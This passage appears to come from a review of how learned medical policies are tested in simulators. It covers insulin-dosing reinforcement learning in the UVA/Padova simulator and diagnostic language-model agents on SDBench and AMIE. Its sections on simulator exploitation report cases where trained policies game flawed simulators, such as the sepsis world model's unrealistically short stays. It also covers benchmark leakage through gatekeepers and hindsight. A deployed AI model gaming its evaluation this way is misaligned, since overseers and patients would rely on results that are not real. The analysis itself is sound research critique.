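Other researchers describe the decision more loosely. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* calls UVA/Padova the only FDA-approved simulation model for diabetes patients and describes its clinical relevance and reliability as "extremely high". Its tests used Simglucose, a free Python copy with 30 virtual patients, which according to its documentation follows the 2008 version. *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* explains that the original restricts researchers to one commercial software package, which is a practical reason to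 use a copy. But the FDA's decision applied only to the original.

Dalla Man and colleagues state that the FDA accepted the 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator for a single meal only. Many studies simulate longer periods, but the researchers warn that simulations of several meals would not be realistic, because a virtual patient's parameters never change.

### Learned policies against standard therapy

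Researchers usually report time in range, the share of time glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and the time below 70. In *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) trained policies in UVA/Padova and compared them with standard basal and bolus doses from a pump that suspends insulin when glucose is low. One policy gave only insulin, and the other could also give glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose.

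| Virtual patients | Standard therapy | Learned policy, insulin only | Learned policy, insulin and glucagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 adults | 77.6% in range | 80.9% | 85.6% |
| 10 adolescents | 55.5% in range | 65.9% | 78.8% |

With insulin alone, the gain is about 48 minutes a day for adults and two and a half hours for adolescents. Zhu and colleagues also report significantly less hypoglycaemia in every scenario.

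*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger reduction in hypoglycaemia. Across simulations of 30 virtual patients, total time with low glucose fell from 4,610 days under baseline control algorithms to 6 days under the learned policy. It is hard to imagine any treatment reducing hypoglycaemia in real patients by a factor of more than 700. The policy may be excellent, it may fit this simulator unusually well, or the baseline algorithms may have done badly.

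More recent studies differ in what they use as standard therapy. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) simulated each virtual adult for 44 days, using the first 30 to warm up the learned policy and scoring the last 14. Its comparators included a meal-bolus rule with a fixed carbohydrate ratio and basal rate, and a PID controller, which sets doses based on how far glucose is from a target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. Even the newer simulator is stated to be valid for only one day, so the scored period alone is 14 times as long.

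*Data-Driven Personalization of Automated Insulin Delivery* (2026) instead compared an insulin controller with itself, with and without a method that adjusts its settings from each patient's data. The test used the latest version of the simulator, with 100 virtual adults whose insulin sensitivity varied within and between days. Average glucose risk was lower with the adjustments. This comparison isolates the effect of the adjustments in the simulator, but it doesn't show that the controller beats a clinician.

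The settings for standard therapy often come from the simulator too. In the 2013 version, Dalla Man and colleagues gave each virtual patient 50 grams of carbohydrate and searched for the bolus that returned glucose to near its starting level after three hours, without letting it rise too far or fall below 90 mg/dL. That bolus determined the patient's carbohydrate ratio. They then calculated the correction factor with the 1700 rule.

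In the 2008 version of the UVA/Padova simulator, the carbohydrate ratio came from the largest bolus that kept glucose above 95% of its fasting level. The average ratio for adults was 10.5 grams per unit in 2008 and 15.9 in 2013, so the standard bolus for a 60-gram meal fell from 5.7 units to 3.8. The virtual patients also changed, so the new definition doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, "standard therapy" can mean quite different doses in two studies that both use UVA/Padova, and a learned policy may look better against one than the other.

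### When the rule and the simulator are wrong together

Suppose a clinician's rule and a very simple simulator both assume that one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL. A patient has a glucose of 220 mg/dL and a target of 120. The rule gives (220 − 120) / 50 = 2 units, and the simulated glucose falls to exactly 120. No other dose does better, so a policy trained in the simulator can only learn to copy the rule.

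Suppose the patient has just been for a run, and one unit really lowers glucose by 80. The table includes a more cautious policy that allows for this.

| Policy and dose | Glucose in the simulator | Glucose in the real patient |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's rule, 2 units | 120 | 60 |
| Learned policy, 2 units | 120 | 60 |
| Cautious policy, 1.25 units | 157.5 | 120 |

The clinician's patient and the learned policy's patient both become hypoglycaemic. The simulator does not predict this, and it ranks the only safe policy last. If the learned policy received data from a fitness tracker, it would learn to ignore them, because exercise has no effect in the simulator. Testing on more virtual patients would not help, because they would all have the same wrong response to insulin.

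This is simulator circularity, in which a test loses independence because its simulator rests on the same expert model as the policy or practice being tested. Here the shared error hides a danger. By contrast, a policy that exploits the simulator's errors shows gains that aren't real, and a poorly tuned comparator makes the policy's advantage look larger than it would against a competent clinician.

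The UVA/Padova simulator isn't fully circular, because its equations don't assume that each unit of insulin lowers glucose by a fixed amount. But according to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*, it doesn't model the effect of physical activity on glucose. A policy trained only on this simulator couldn't have learned to give less insulin after a run.

The builders' check of the virtual patients is also somewhat circular. Dalla Man and colleagues report that the correction factors of their 2013 virtual patients have a similar distribution to those of real patients. But the virtual factors come from the 1700 rule, which they chose to imitate how clinicians set the real ones. If clinicians used the same rule, the match shows that virtual patients use realistic amounts of insulin each day, not that an extra unit lowers their glucose by the amount the rule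 predicts.

The 2008 version of the simulator did underestimate the risk of hypoglycaemia. In *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces* (2014), Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues acknowledge that hypoglycaemia was much more frequent in trials of artificial pancreas systems than in the simulator. The builders had to strengthen the simulated effect of insulin at low glucose levels. They discovered the error only because developers went on to test the systems in people.

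### When a policy exploits the simulator's mistakes

As with the models built from sepsis records, a learning algorithm tends to pick doses that its simulator overrates. Suppose a programming error stops glucose from falling below 75. A dose of 3.5 units should lower glucose from 220 to 45, but the simulator outputs 75. Large doses would then lower high glucose quickly at no risk in the simulator, and a policy trained there would learn to give them. The clinician's rule never gives such a dose, so it would gain nothing from the error, and the learned policy would appear better than the clinician.

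Something similar happens in a sepsis simulator. Kiani, Wang and Xu (2019), in *Sepsis World Model*, trained neural networks on the same Boston intensive care records that Gottesman and colleagues used. One network predicts a patient's next state after a dose, another predicts when the stay ends, and a third predicts whether the patient lives. They then trained a policy on these simulated patients, with a reward of +15 for survival and −15 for death.

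The policy mostly chose a single action, and its simulated stays were very short. Kiani and colleagues suspected that their simulator had overfitted a small set of treatments that had gone well in the records. They tried penalising extreme doses, but the policy's choices were no more varied and the stays were still unrealistic. A third reward, based on organ function and a blood test as well as survival, produced a more realistic mix of doses, but the stays were still very short. They concluded that the network that ends a patient's stay was probably overfitted.

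That network predicted each step with 97.3% accuracy. If errors at different steps were independent, it would predict all 13 steps of an average stay correctly only about 70% of the time (0.973¹³). A learning algorithm can also exploit these errors. If the network wrongly ends some stays early with the patient alive, rewarding the algorithm for survival will push it toward doses that trigger this.

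UVA/Padova is less vulnerable to this kind of exploitation because its builders based its equations on physiology, so its response to an unusual dose doesn't depend on a handful of records. But the builders also have limited data on very low glucose. Dalla Man and colleagues checked the new model of insulin's effect against 32 patients whose glucose they lowered to 50 mg/dL. A policy that takes virtual patients below that level relies on simulator behaviour that this experiment didn't test.

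The problem is likely to become more common as researchers build more simulators from health records. In *Medical world models in healthcare*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) screened 1,455 records and found only 14 studies that met their strict definition of a learned medical simulator. Most work in the field is retrospective, preclinical or limited to one task. They warn that newer generative models make it easier to produce patient histories that look plausible but aren't clinically valid.

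### When the comparator is badly tuned

A learned policy can also outperform standard therapy because researchers gave the therapy the wrong settings. Suppose one unit lowers a virtual patient's glucose by 50, in the simulator and in reality, but the researchers program the clinician's rule with a correction factor of 100. From 220, the rule gives 1 unit and leaves glucose at 170, while the learned policy gives 2 units and reaches 120. The simulator is accurate for both doses, and the learned policy is better than this version of the rule. But a clinician who saw the high readings would change the setting, and the advantage would disappear.

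Kovatchev and colleagues' demonstration of their simulator is an example of this uncertainty. A PID controller tended to give too much insulin and cause hypoglycaemia a few hours after meals, while a controller that was told about meals in advance generally avoided this. They add that the PID controller might have done better with different tuning. Some of the difference also came from the meal information, which the PID controller did not have.

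The 2025 comparison with a 30-day warm-up raises the same issue. In real care, a clinician could use those 30 days to adjust the carbohydrate ratio and basal rate, but the study kept both fixed. A fairer test would give standard therapy the same 30 days of data and let a clinician, or a published titration rule, change its settings. If the policy still had better results, researchers could more reasonably attribute the difference to its individual decisions.

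This problem is easier to fix than the other two because researchers can investigate it within the simulator. They can publish the comparator's settings, search for better ones and see how much of the gain remains. A well-tuned comparator doesn't remove the risk of circularity, though. Even if the clinician's rule were tuned perfectly in a simulator that ignores exercise, it would still let the runner's glucose fall to 60.

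### How small errors in the simulator add up

A result called the simulation lemma relates errors in a simulator to errors in the estimated value of a policy. Let $P$ be the real probabilities of moving from one patient state to the next after a dose, and let $\hat{P}$ be the simulator's. Suppose that for every state and dose, the two never disagree by more than $\varepsilon$ about the probability of any event at the next step. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and the discount factor per step is $\gamma$, then for any policy $\pi$

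$$\left|V^{\pi}_{P} - V^{\pi}_{\hat{P}}\right| \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The term $1-\gamma$ is squared because the simulator can make an error at every step, and each error can affect every later step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a maximum reward of 1, the bound is 99, and the highest possible value is 100. The lemma therefore does not rule out that a simulator that is never off by more than 1 percentage point is almost completely wrong about the policy's value.

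For time in range, the calculation is simpler. Give the policy a reward of 1 for each step in range, don't discount later steps, and divide the total by the number of steps, $H$. After $t$ steps, the simulated and real probabilities of being in range can differ by at most $t\varepsilon$. Averaging over all the steps gives

$$\text{error in time in range} \le \frac{\varepsilon\,(H-1)}{2}$$

The table applies this to a policy that makes a decision every three minutes, as in the 2025 study.

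| Period simulated | Decisions | Bound when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1% | Bound when $\varepsilon$ is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hours | 80 | 4 points | 40 points |
| One day | 480 | 24 points | More than 100 points |
| 14 days | 6,720 | More than 100 points | More than 100 points |

A bound above 100 percentage points gives no information. Zhu and colleagues reported a gain of 3.3 points for adults on insulin alone. To guarantee an error no larger than that over 14 days, the simulator's probabilities would have to be within about 1 in 100,000 of the real ones at every step, and no study of real patients could establish such accuracy.

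A real simulator may do much better than the lemma's bound. The bound covers the worst case, in which every error pushes in the same direction and never fades, whereas a wrong prediction at breakfast usually matters little by the next morning, once the insulin has worn off. The bound can also be too strict about small errors. If a simulator predicts with certainty that glucose will be 119 and it turns out to be 120, this counts as the largest possible disagreement. Other versions of the lemma use the distance between the two values, but they require a limit on how quickly small differences grow.

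However, the lemma's guarantee requires $\varepsilon$ to cover every state and dose the policy might reach. Checks against ordinary patients provide little evidence of how large the error is at doses clinicians never give. The lemma is therefore little help in certifying a policy, but it explains why accurate short-term predictions aren't enough.

### When errors cancel in a comparison

Researchers often defend a simulator by saying that they need only the difference in value between two policies, not the exact value of either. If the simulator overstates the value of policy A by $e_A$ and of policy B by $e_B$, it overstates A's advantage by $e_A - e_B$, so the estimated advantage is correct whenever the two errors are equal.

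Suppose time in range in a simulator is 75% under a learned policy and 70% under standard therapy. If the simulator overstates both by 8 points, the true figures are 67% and 62%, and the learned policy is still 5 points better. If it overstates the learned policy by 14 points and standard therapy by 8, the true figures are 61% and 62%, and standard therapy is 1 point better.

Errors tend to cancel when the policies give similar doses in similar situations, or when an error affects everyone equally, as when a glucose sensor always reads a little high. They are less likely to cancel when only one policy learned in the simulator. If that policy is A, $e_A$ is likely to be the larger error. Tuning standard therapy's settings in the same simulator may reduce this imbalance, but a rule with two or three settings has far fewer ways to exploit an error than a neural network.

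A policy can be unsafe even when the simulator's errors cancel perfectly. In the exercise example, the simulator overstates the final glucose level by 60 mg/dL for both the clinician's rule and the learned policy. The errors cancel, and the simulator correctly shows no difference between them, but both patients' actual glucose level is 60 mg/dL. A practitioner benchmark in a simulator can therefore compare the two policies correctly and still miss a danger that a test with a fixed safety limit, in an accurate model, would have found.

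### Making the simulated test more independent

One remedy is to repeat the test in a simulator that other people built from other data. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* describes a Cambridge University simulator with its own virtual patients, which researchers use to test the effects of lost sensor data, unannounced meals and wrong carbohydrate estimates. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* describes an Oregon Health & Science University simulator that includes exercise. Its builders used equations that differ from UVA/Padova's, and data from 20 patients who had followed various meal and exercise schedules. They checked it on virtual twins of the same 20 people, which is weaker evidence than a check on new patients.

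Simulators with different names aren't necessarily independent. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a useful new simulator for type 1 and type 2 diabetes that allows for patients who don't follow advice. Its glucose model builds on the UVA/Padova family, however, so an error in the original equations could appear in both. Independent teams could also make the same mistake because they read the same textbooks. A regulator should therefore ask which data and assumptions two simulators share before counting their agreement as extra evidence.

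Researchers can also vary the parameters of a single simulator. In the exercise example, they could test the 2-unit dose on patients whose glucose falls by anything from 30 to 80 per unit. The final level would range from 160 down to 60, and the danger would be obvious. If they tried only 40 to 60, it would range from 140 to 100, and the dose would look safe. This method works only if the range someone chooses includes the real value. Varying parameters also can't add an effect that the equations leave out.

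For the same reason, testing on unseen virtual patients is a fairly weak safeguard. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) divides 30 virtual patients into 18 for training, 6 for validation and 6 for testing. This can reveal a policy that has memorised its training patients, but not one that exploits the simulator's equations, because all 30 patients are simulated with the same equations.

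A better check is to predict what will happen to real patients and then see whether the prediction was right. Visentin and colleagues did part of this in 2014, when they compared the revised simulator with 96 glucose curves recorded from 24 patients after dinner and breakfast. The simulator reproduced the frequency of hypoglycaemia well. But they compared the 24 patients with 100 virtual adults, which tested whether the virtual group looked realistic, not whether the simulator could predict an individual's response. Several of the researchers had helped to build the simulator.

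A simulator can match the distribution of insulin responses across a group and still be wrong about every individual. Suppose one unit lowers Anna's glucose by 30 and Ben's by 80, but the simulator swaps the two values. The distribution is still correct. If Ben starts at 220, the simulator predicts that 2 units will lower his glucose to 160, which looks safe, but it would actually fall to 60.

To catch such errors, researchers would record a prediction for each patient before the dose, including an interval for how low glucose might go. An outside group would then compare the prediction with the sensor readings. The test should include exercise, illness and the situations where the learned policy and the clinician disagree most. For safety, researchers could start with small differences in dose, which would provide strong evidence about those differences but little about larger ones.

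### Learned insulin policies in human trials

A trial in people tests a policy against patients' actual responses instead of a simulator's assumptions. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) report a proof-of-concept trial in type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes insulin but responds to it poorly. They trained the policy with the help of a patient model and tested it on 16 patients. Average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL).

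The result shows that glucose can improve while a learned policy guides insulin treatment in a small, supervised study. Without a comparison group, the study can't show that the policy did better than clinicians would have, because patients' glucose often improves when anyone pays closer attention to their insulin. The trial was also too small to provide much evidence about rare harm. Even if none of 16 patients has severe hypoglycaemia, the true rate could be as high as 17%.

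Wu and colleagues have since run a randomised successor, which *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) cites. It tested learning-based decisions about meal boluses in adults with type 2 diabetes. Randomisation protects such a trial from the effect of closer attention, provided that both groups receive equal attention. Clinicians should also adjust the comparison group's doses as actively as they normally would, or the trial will have the same weak comparator as some of the simulated studies.

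Both trials concern type 2 diabetes, so they don't show whether a gain in UVA/Padova's simulated type 1 patients would carry over to real ones. Testing this would require enrolling people with type 1 diabetes and publishing the simulator's predicted time in range and hypoglycaemia for each group before the trial began. If the policy helped patients but the predictions were wrong, doctors would still have a useful policy, but regulators would have a reason to trust the simulator less next time.

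## Diagnosis: language-model agents and physicians on simulated patients

Testing a policy for diagnosis requires a simulated patient who can describe symptoms and supply test results, whereas an insulin simulator mainly has to calculate glucose. Researchers use actors or language models to play the patient. The policy is an agent, a program that uses a language model to decide which question to ask or test to order next, and when to stop. In one prominent comparison, Microsoft's agent correctly diagnosed about 80% of difficult cases and physicians about 20%.

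### Microsoft's interactive cases

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025) converts 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench). The journal chooses these cases for their difficulty and teaching value. Each begins with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 52-year-old man in Argentina with a fever, failing lungs and cloudy areas on his chest images. The agent or physician can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis.

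Another language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file, including the diagnosis. It is instructed to reveal only what a clinician would learn from the question asked or the test ordered. If a participant orders a test that isn't in the file, the gatekeeper generates a plausible result. In early trials it answered "Not Available" instead, which revealed that the participant was on the wrong track.

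A third model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same as under the true diagnosis. A case costs $300 per visit plus the price of each test. Most test prices come from an American health system's price list.

Microsoft's agent, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors, whose roles are to rank the likely diagnoses, choose tests, argue against the leading diagnosis, watch the cost and check for mistakes. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. MAI-DxO's questions covered this before it ordered any tests, and it reached the right diagnosis for $795. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the five roles, treated an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests, spent $3,431 and reached the wrong diagnosis.

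| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the agents' figures cover all 304. The agents tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set, so the difference in cases doesn't explain the gap. Most of the 56 appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models probably hadn't memorised the answers.

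The grader is a more obvious possible source of bias, because it runs on o3, like the agent. But when Microsoft's in-house physicians regraded 112 diagnoses, half made by the agent and half by people, they disagreed with the grader on only five. They thought four of those five grades were too strict.

### Professionals under exam conditions

Of the 21 physicians, 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They practised in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. This was sensible because the cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer.

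The ban still removed much of what makes a physician competent in practice. A doctor with a puzzling patient can look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a generalist wouldn't normally take a complex cancer case all the way to diagnosis. The physicians had no time limit, but they also had an incentive to hurry, because the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each.

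The 19.9% baseline therefore measures how professionals perform under exam conditions, not in practice. It is the rate at which generalists can name an obscure disease from memory in about 12 minutes. The agent was not limited in this way, because language models are trained on much of the medical literature. British insurers made a similar point when they asked for self-driving cars to be compared with people driving modern cars.

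The best physician reached 41%, so the agent knows more than a lone generalist. Access to textbooks and specialists would presumably raise the physicians' average score, but nobody knows whether it would rise to 40% or to 75%. Researchers could find out by giving physicians an offline medical library and letting them pay for a specialist's opinion from the same budget as the tests. Nori and colleagues ask whether the agent should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team.

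No patient in SDBench is healthy or has a harmless complaint, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms. Suppose 10,000 people see a doctor about tiredness and 10 of them have a rare disease. If the benchmark's accuracies carried over, the agent would find 8 of the 10 and the physicians 2. But if the agent also wrongly diagnosed the disease in 2% of the others, that would be about 200 false alarms. We can't tell from SDBench whether the rate is 2% or 20%. The cost per case would also be quite different if it included the tests that follow false alarms.

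### Actors instead of a gatekeeper

*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) compared Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) with 20 primary-care physicians, using actors trained to play patients. Each actor had a text conversation with AMIE and one with a physician, in random order and without being told which was which. Specialist physicians then rated both consultations. The peer-reviewed version, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, covers 159 scenarios from clinical providers in Canada, Britain and India. In these scenarios, AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians'. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26.

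This test is more independent than SDBench in one respect, because human actors played the patients. AMIE was trained partly on conversations in which it played the doctor, the patient and a critic who knew the true diagnosis. If Google had also tested it on those simulated patients, the agent and the test would have relied on the same model, as in some insulin studies.

The scenarios also came from clinical providers rather than a journal's hardest cases, so the comparison was less biased against generalists. The measures covered how the doctor took a history and treated the patient, whereas SDBench records only the final diagnosis and the total cost.

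However, the physicians had to work by text chat, which Tu and colleagues say was unfamiliar to them and isn't representative of usual practice. They couldn't hear a patient's breathing or press on a sore abdomen. Text chat doesn't handicap a language model, which can easily write long, considerate replies. The format could have affected both diagnosis and the ratings of empathy, though it probably matters more for the ratings. Google's later studies added skin photographs and heart tracings (*Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025)) and repeat visits (*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*), but still used actors as patients.

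In both companies' tests, physicians worked without some of their usual resources. In SDBench they could not consult reference works or colleagues, and in the AMIE study they could not hear, see or examine the patient.

### How the answer gets into the case

Hindsight is a problem for any test that uses old cases. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) gives the invented example of a 68-year-old woman who arrives at hospital feeling weak. The triage nurse records her complaint, a fast pulse and low blood pressure. After doctors find bleeding in her gut, somebody writes a case summary that mentions two days of black, tarry stools and daily ibuprofen. Those details make the diagnosis much easier, even though the summary never names the bleeding.

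She might have mentioned the stools on arrival if someone had asked. Knowing to ask is part of the skill that an interactive test is meant to measure, but anyone who reads the summary learns about the stools without asking.

A simulator that is given the diagnosis can also reveal it through test results. Suppose a blood test is abnormal in only 60% of people with a certain disease. A language model told that the patient has the disease may generate an abnormal result every time, which would make the test far more useful in the simulation than on a ward.

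Nori and colleagues had physicians check 508 of the gatekeeper's responses for leaks. The physicians flagged eight as potential problems but decided after discussion that none had given away the diagnosis. By the rule of three, up to about 0.6% of responses could still leak it. A physician diagnosing a case made about 14 requests, so leaks could affect up to 8% of cases. Someone who reads one response at a time would also have trouble noticing that the results are too typical overall.

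### An audit of hindsight

Zhu and colleagues measured these leaks on 27,489 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, a successor to the database that trained the AI Clinician. They tested several simulators of laboratory results, some trained on patient records and others simply prompted to act as gatekeepers. Each simulator could run in up to three versions:

- S+ received the patient's history from the discharge summary and the final diagnosis.
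- S− received the history without the diagnosis.
- S0 received only the patient's sex and main complaint.

To detect leaks, the researchers trained a classifier on real laboratory results to pick the diagnosis from 50 categories, then gave it simulated results. If a simulator leaks the answer, the classifier should do better on the simulated results than on real ones. Before each test, the researchers wrote down what would count as a positive finding. The table lists all seven tests in chronological order. "Probability" is the average probability that a classifier gave to the true diagnosis.

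| Test | Question | Result (95% interval) | Criterion met |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Are results from a trained S+ simulator more revealing than real ones? | Accuracy 8.0 points lower (3.4 points either way) | No |
| A | Does telling a gatekeeper the diagnosis make its results more revealing? | Accuracy +0.7 points (−0.4 to +1.7) | No |
| A2 | Are a gatekeeper's S+ results more revealing than both real and S0 results? | Probability −0.143 against real (−0.172 to −0.114), +0.017 against S0 (+0.007 to +0.027) | No |
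| A′1 | Does a benchmark-style summary reveal more than the main complaint? | Probability +0.002 (−0.008 to +0.013) | No |
| A′2 | Does an agent score higher with an S+ gatekeeper than with S0? | Accuracy 0.0 points (−1.5 to +1.5) | No |
| A′3 | Are S+ results from a larger gatekeeper more revealing than real ones? | Probability −0.117 (−0.146 to −0.089) | No |
| E1 | Do benchmark texts make diagnosis easier than arrival records, in new patients? | Accuracy +11.1 points for summaries (8.9 to 13.2), +18.1 for discharge histories (15.8 to 20.3) | Yes |

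The failed tests give no support to the obvious worry about a gatekeeper that knows the answer. In every simulator where Zhu and colleagues compared S+ with S−, adding the diagnosis improved the classifier's accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Simulated results were actually less informative than real ones. The researchers measured this as the share of the real signal that survives,

$$\text{signal retained} = \frac{\bar p_{\text{simulated}} - 1/50}{\bar p_{\text{real}} - 1/50}$$

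where $\bar p$ is the average probability given to the true diagnosis and 1/50 is what guessing would achieve. If $\bar p$ is 0.27 with real results and 0.07 with simulated ones, for example, 20% of the signal survives. When the simulators had only the patient's profile to work from, prompted gatekeepers retained 16% to 32% by one classifier and 43% to 62% by another. A trained simulator retained 72% and 76%.

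Two of the failures are weak evidence either way. Test A′1 compared probabilities from two classifiers, one of which was systematically less confident than the other. The summaries had raised accuracy from 35.7% to 49.1%, but Zhu and colleagues kept to their rule and reported the test as failed. In A′2, the agent scored 19.3% with either gatekeeper and 19.6% with no laboratory results, so it was ignoring the results and the test couldn't show whether they leak.

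A later analysis, not planned in advance, is less reassuring about gatekeepers. It used a stronger agent and covered 175 patients with conditions that doctors usually diagnose from blood and urine tests. The true diagnosis was among the agent's five best guesses 9.1 percentage points more often with S+ results than with S0 results, and 8.0 percentage points more often than with real results.

The likely reason is that the gatekeeper's blood test results were too typical of the disease. Of the real results that were normal despite the disease, the gatekeeper reported 61% as abnormal when it was given the history and diagnosis, and 39% when it was given only the complaint. A few decisive values may have helped the agent even though the rest were mostly noise.

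### The written case leaks more than the simulator

The one test that succeeded, E1, repeated an earlier comparison of texts about the same 1,053 patients. The table shows the average accuracy of four language models that read each text once, and of six agents that could also order examinations and get the real results.

| What the model read | Four models, text only | Six agents with examinations |
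|---|---|---|
| V1: summary in the style of a benchmark, with cases that gave away the diagnosis filtered out | 39.7% | 37.9% |
| V2: history from the discharge summary | 45.3% | 43.2% |
| V3: reconstruction of what staff knew on arrival | 25.4% | 30.7% |
| V4: sex and main complaint only | 25.2% | Not tested |

Deleting every diagnosis term from the texts left the gaps almost unchanged, so the filters that benchmark builders use can't solve the problem. Writing style doesn't explain the gaps, since accuracy rose by only 1.5 points when a language model rewrote V3 as a story. But a differently worded prompt reduced the advantage of the summaries to 10.0 points and that of the discharge histories to 7.1, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

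Hindsight explains only part of the gap. MIMIC-IV has no notes of what patients told the doctor on arrival, so V3 leaves out things a competent doctor would have learned by asking. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper bound on the effect of hindsight. Their study covered one hospital, 50 common conditions, laboratory results and models they could run themselves. SDBench uses a different gatekeeper and much rarer diseases, which doctors often identify from scans and tissue samples. A simulated scan report can hint at the diagnosis more easily than a simulated sodium level can.

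The audit is a good reason not to treat SDBench's 80% as the accuracy the agent would have at a bedside. It is weaker evidence about the gap between the agent and the physicians, because both started from the same text. Details included with hindsight would leave the gap unchanged if they helped both equally, but would widen it if the agent were better at recognizing why a detail was there, perhaps because it was trained on thousands of published cases. Zhu and colleagues tested no physicians, so we don't know which happened.

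Hindsight mostly raised the agents' scores and changed their ranking little. The six agents form 15 pairs, and only one pair changed order between V1 and V3. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in reversed order, is therefore (14 − 1) / 15 = 0.87.

### Changing the simulated patient

A ranking could also depend on how the simulated patient behaves. In *MIND*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to interview psychiatric patients and sort them into four groups: depression, anxiety, both, or something else. They trained it on 1,200 Chinese patient records and tested it on patients simulated from another 400, using two simulator settings. The policy beat the best competing method in both, by 8.8 points in the standard setting (69.0% against 60.2%) and 7.3 points in the other.

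This is mildly encouraging. But both settings draw on the same 400 records, and they may share faults, such as simulated patients who explain themselves too clearly. Absolute scores can also vary a lot. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 49.5% in Li and colleagues' first setting to 40.5% in their second. Zhu and colleagues cite an audit by Dutta and colleagues in which agents' scores changed substantially with the patient simulator.

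The use of simulated patients matters more when a benchmark compares agents with physicians than when it compares agents with each other. A stable ranking of agents doesn't show that physicians would keep their place in it. A doctor who relies on a patient's hesitation or tone of voice may do worse with simulated patients, whichever model plays them.

Physicians asked to judge which simulated patients are realistic may not agree. In *Think Like a Doctor*, Won, Kook and Jo (2026) made a simulated patient describe symptoms more vaguely, as real patients often do. Three physicians compared its replies with the original simulator's in 41 conversations. They preferred the vaguer patient in 46.3% of cases and the original in 24.4%, and called the two comparable in the rest.

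Won and colleagues report that two of the three physicians agreed in 70% of cases, but three people choosing at random among three equally likely answers would produce at least one matching pair 78% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was near zero. Gwet's AC1, another measure of agreement, was 0.06 overall and 0.48 where the physicians felt confident. The preference for vaguer patients may be real, but this is weak evidence that those patients are realistic.

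Annotators found that only 0.75% of the simulator's replies contradicted the patient's file. But two physicians who read ten full conversations noticed simulated patients offering their own diagnosis, as in "it seems related to my previous clot problem". Such replies can reveal the diagnosis even when they are consistent with the file.

### AMIE with real patients

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version of AMIE at a Boston primary-care clinic. One hundred patients with urgent but non-emergency problems chatted with it up to five days before their appointment, while a physician watched. The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety. They stepped in three times to clarify or correct something, such as when AMIE treated a past operation as upcoming. No stops in 100 conversations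 is compatible with a true stop rate of up to 3%.

For the 98 patients who kept their appointment, three doctors worked out the final diagnosis from the medical records eight weeks later. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis in 90% of cases. It was among the top three in 75% and was the first choice in 56%. The study doesn't report the same accuracy figures for the clinic's staff. Physicians rated the diagnoses and treatment plans from AMIE and the staff without being told whose they were. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans, but they rated the staff's plans as more practical and cost-effective.

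However, the staff received AMIE's conversation and its list of diagnoses before the visit, so they may have drawn on that list in making their own. They could also examine the patient, while AMIE had only the chat.

AMIE's 90% may be inflated in a similar way. In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it was often just the judgement of a clinician who might have read AMIE's suggestions. AMIE may therefore have influenced the diagnoses it was scored against. Its accuracy tended to be higher in the 52 unconfirmed cases.

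The patients were also an easier group than a clinic normally sees. Brodeur and colleagues excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints, and required patients to speak English and have access to a computer. They switched to a faster, slightly weaker base model after 50 conversations. They tested for differences rather than for non-inferiority within a margin, so their results don't establish that AMIE's diagnoses were as good as the staff's.

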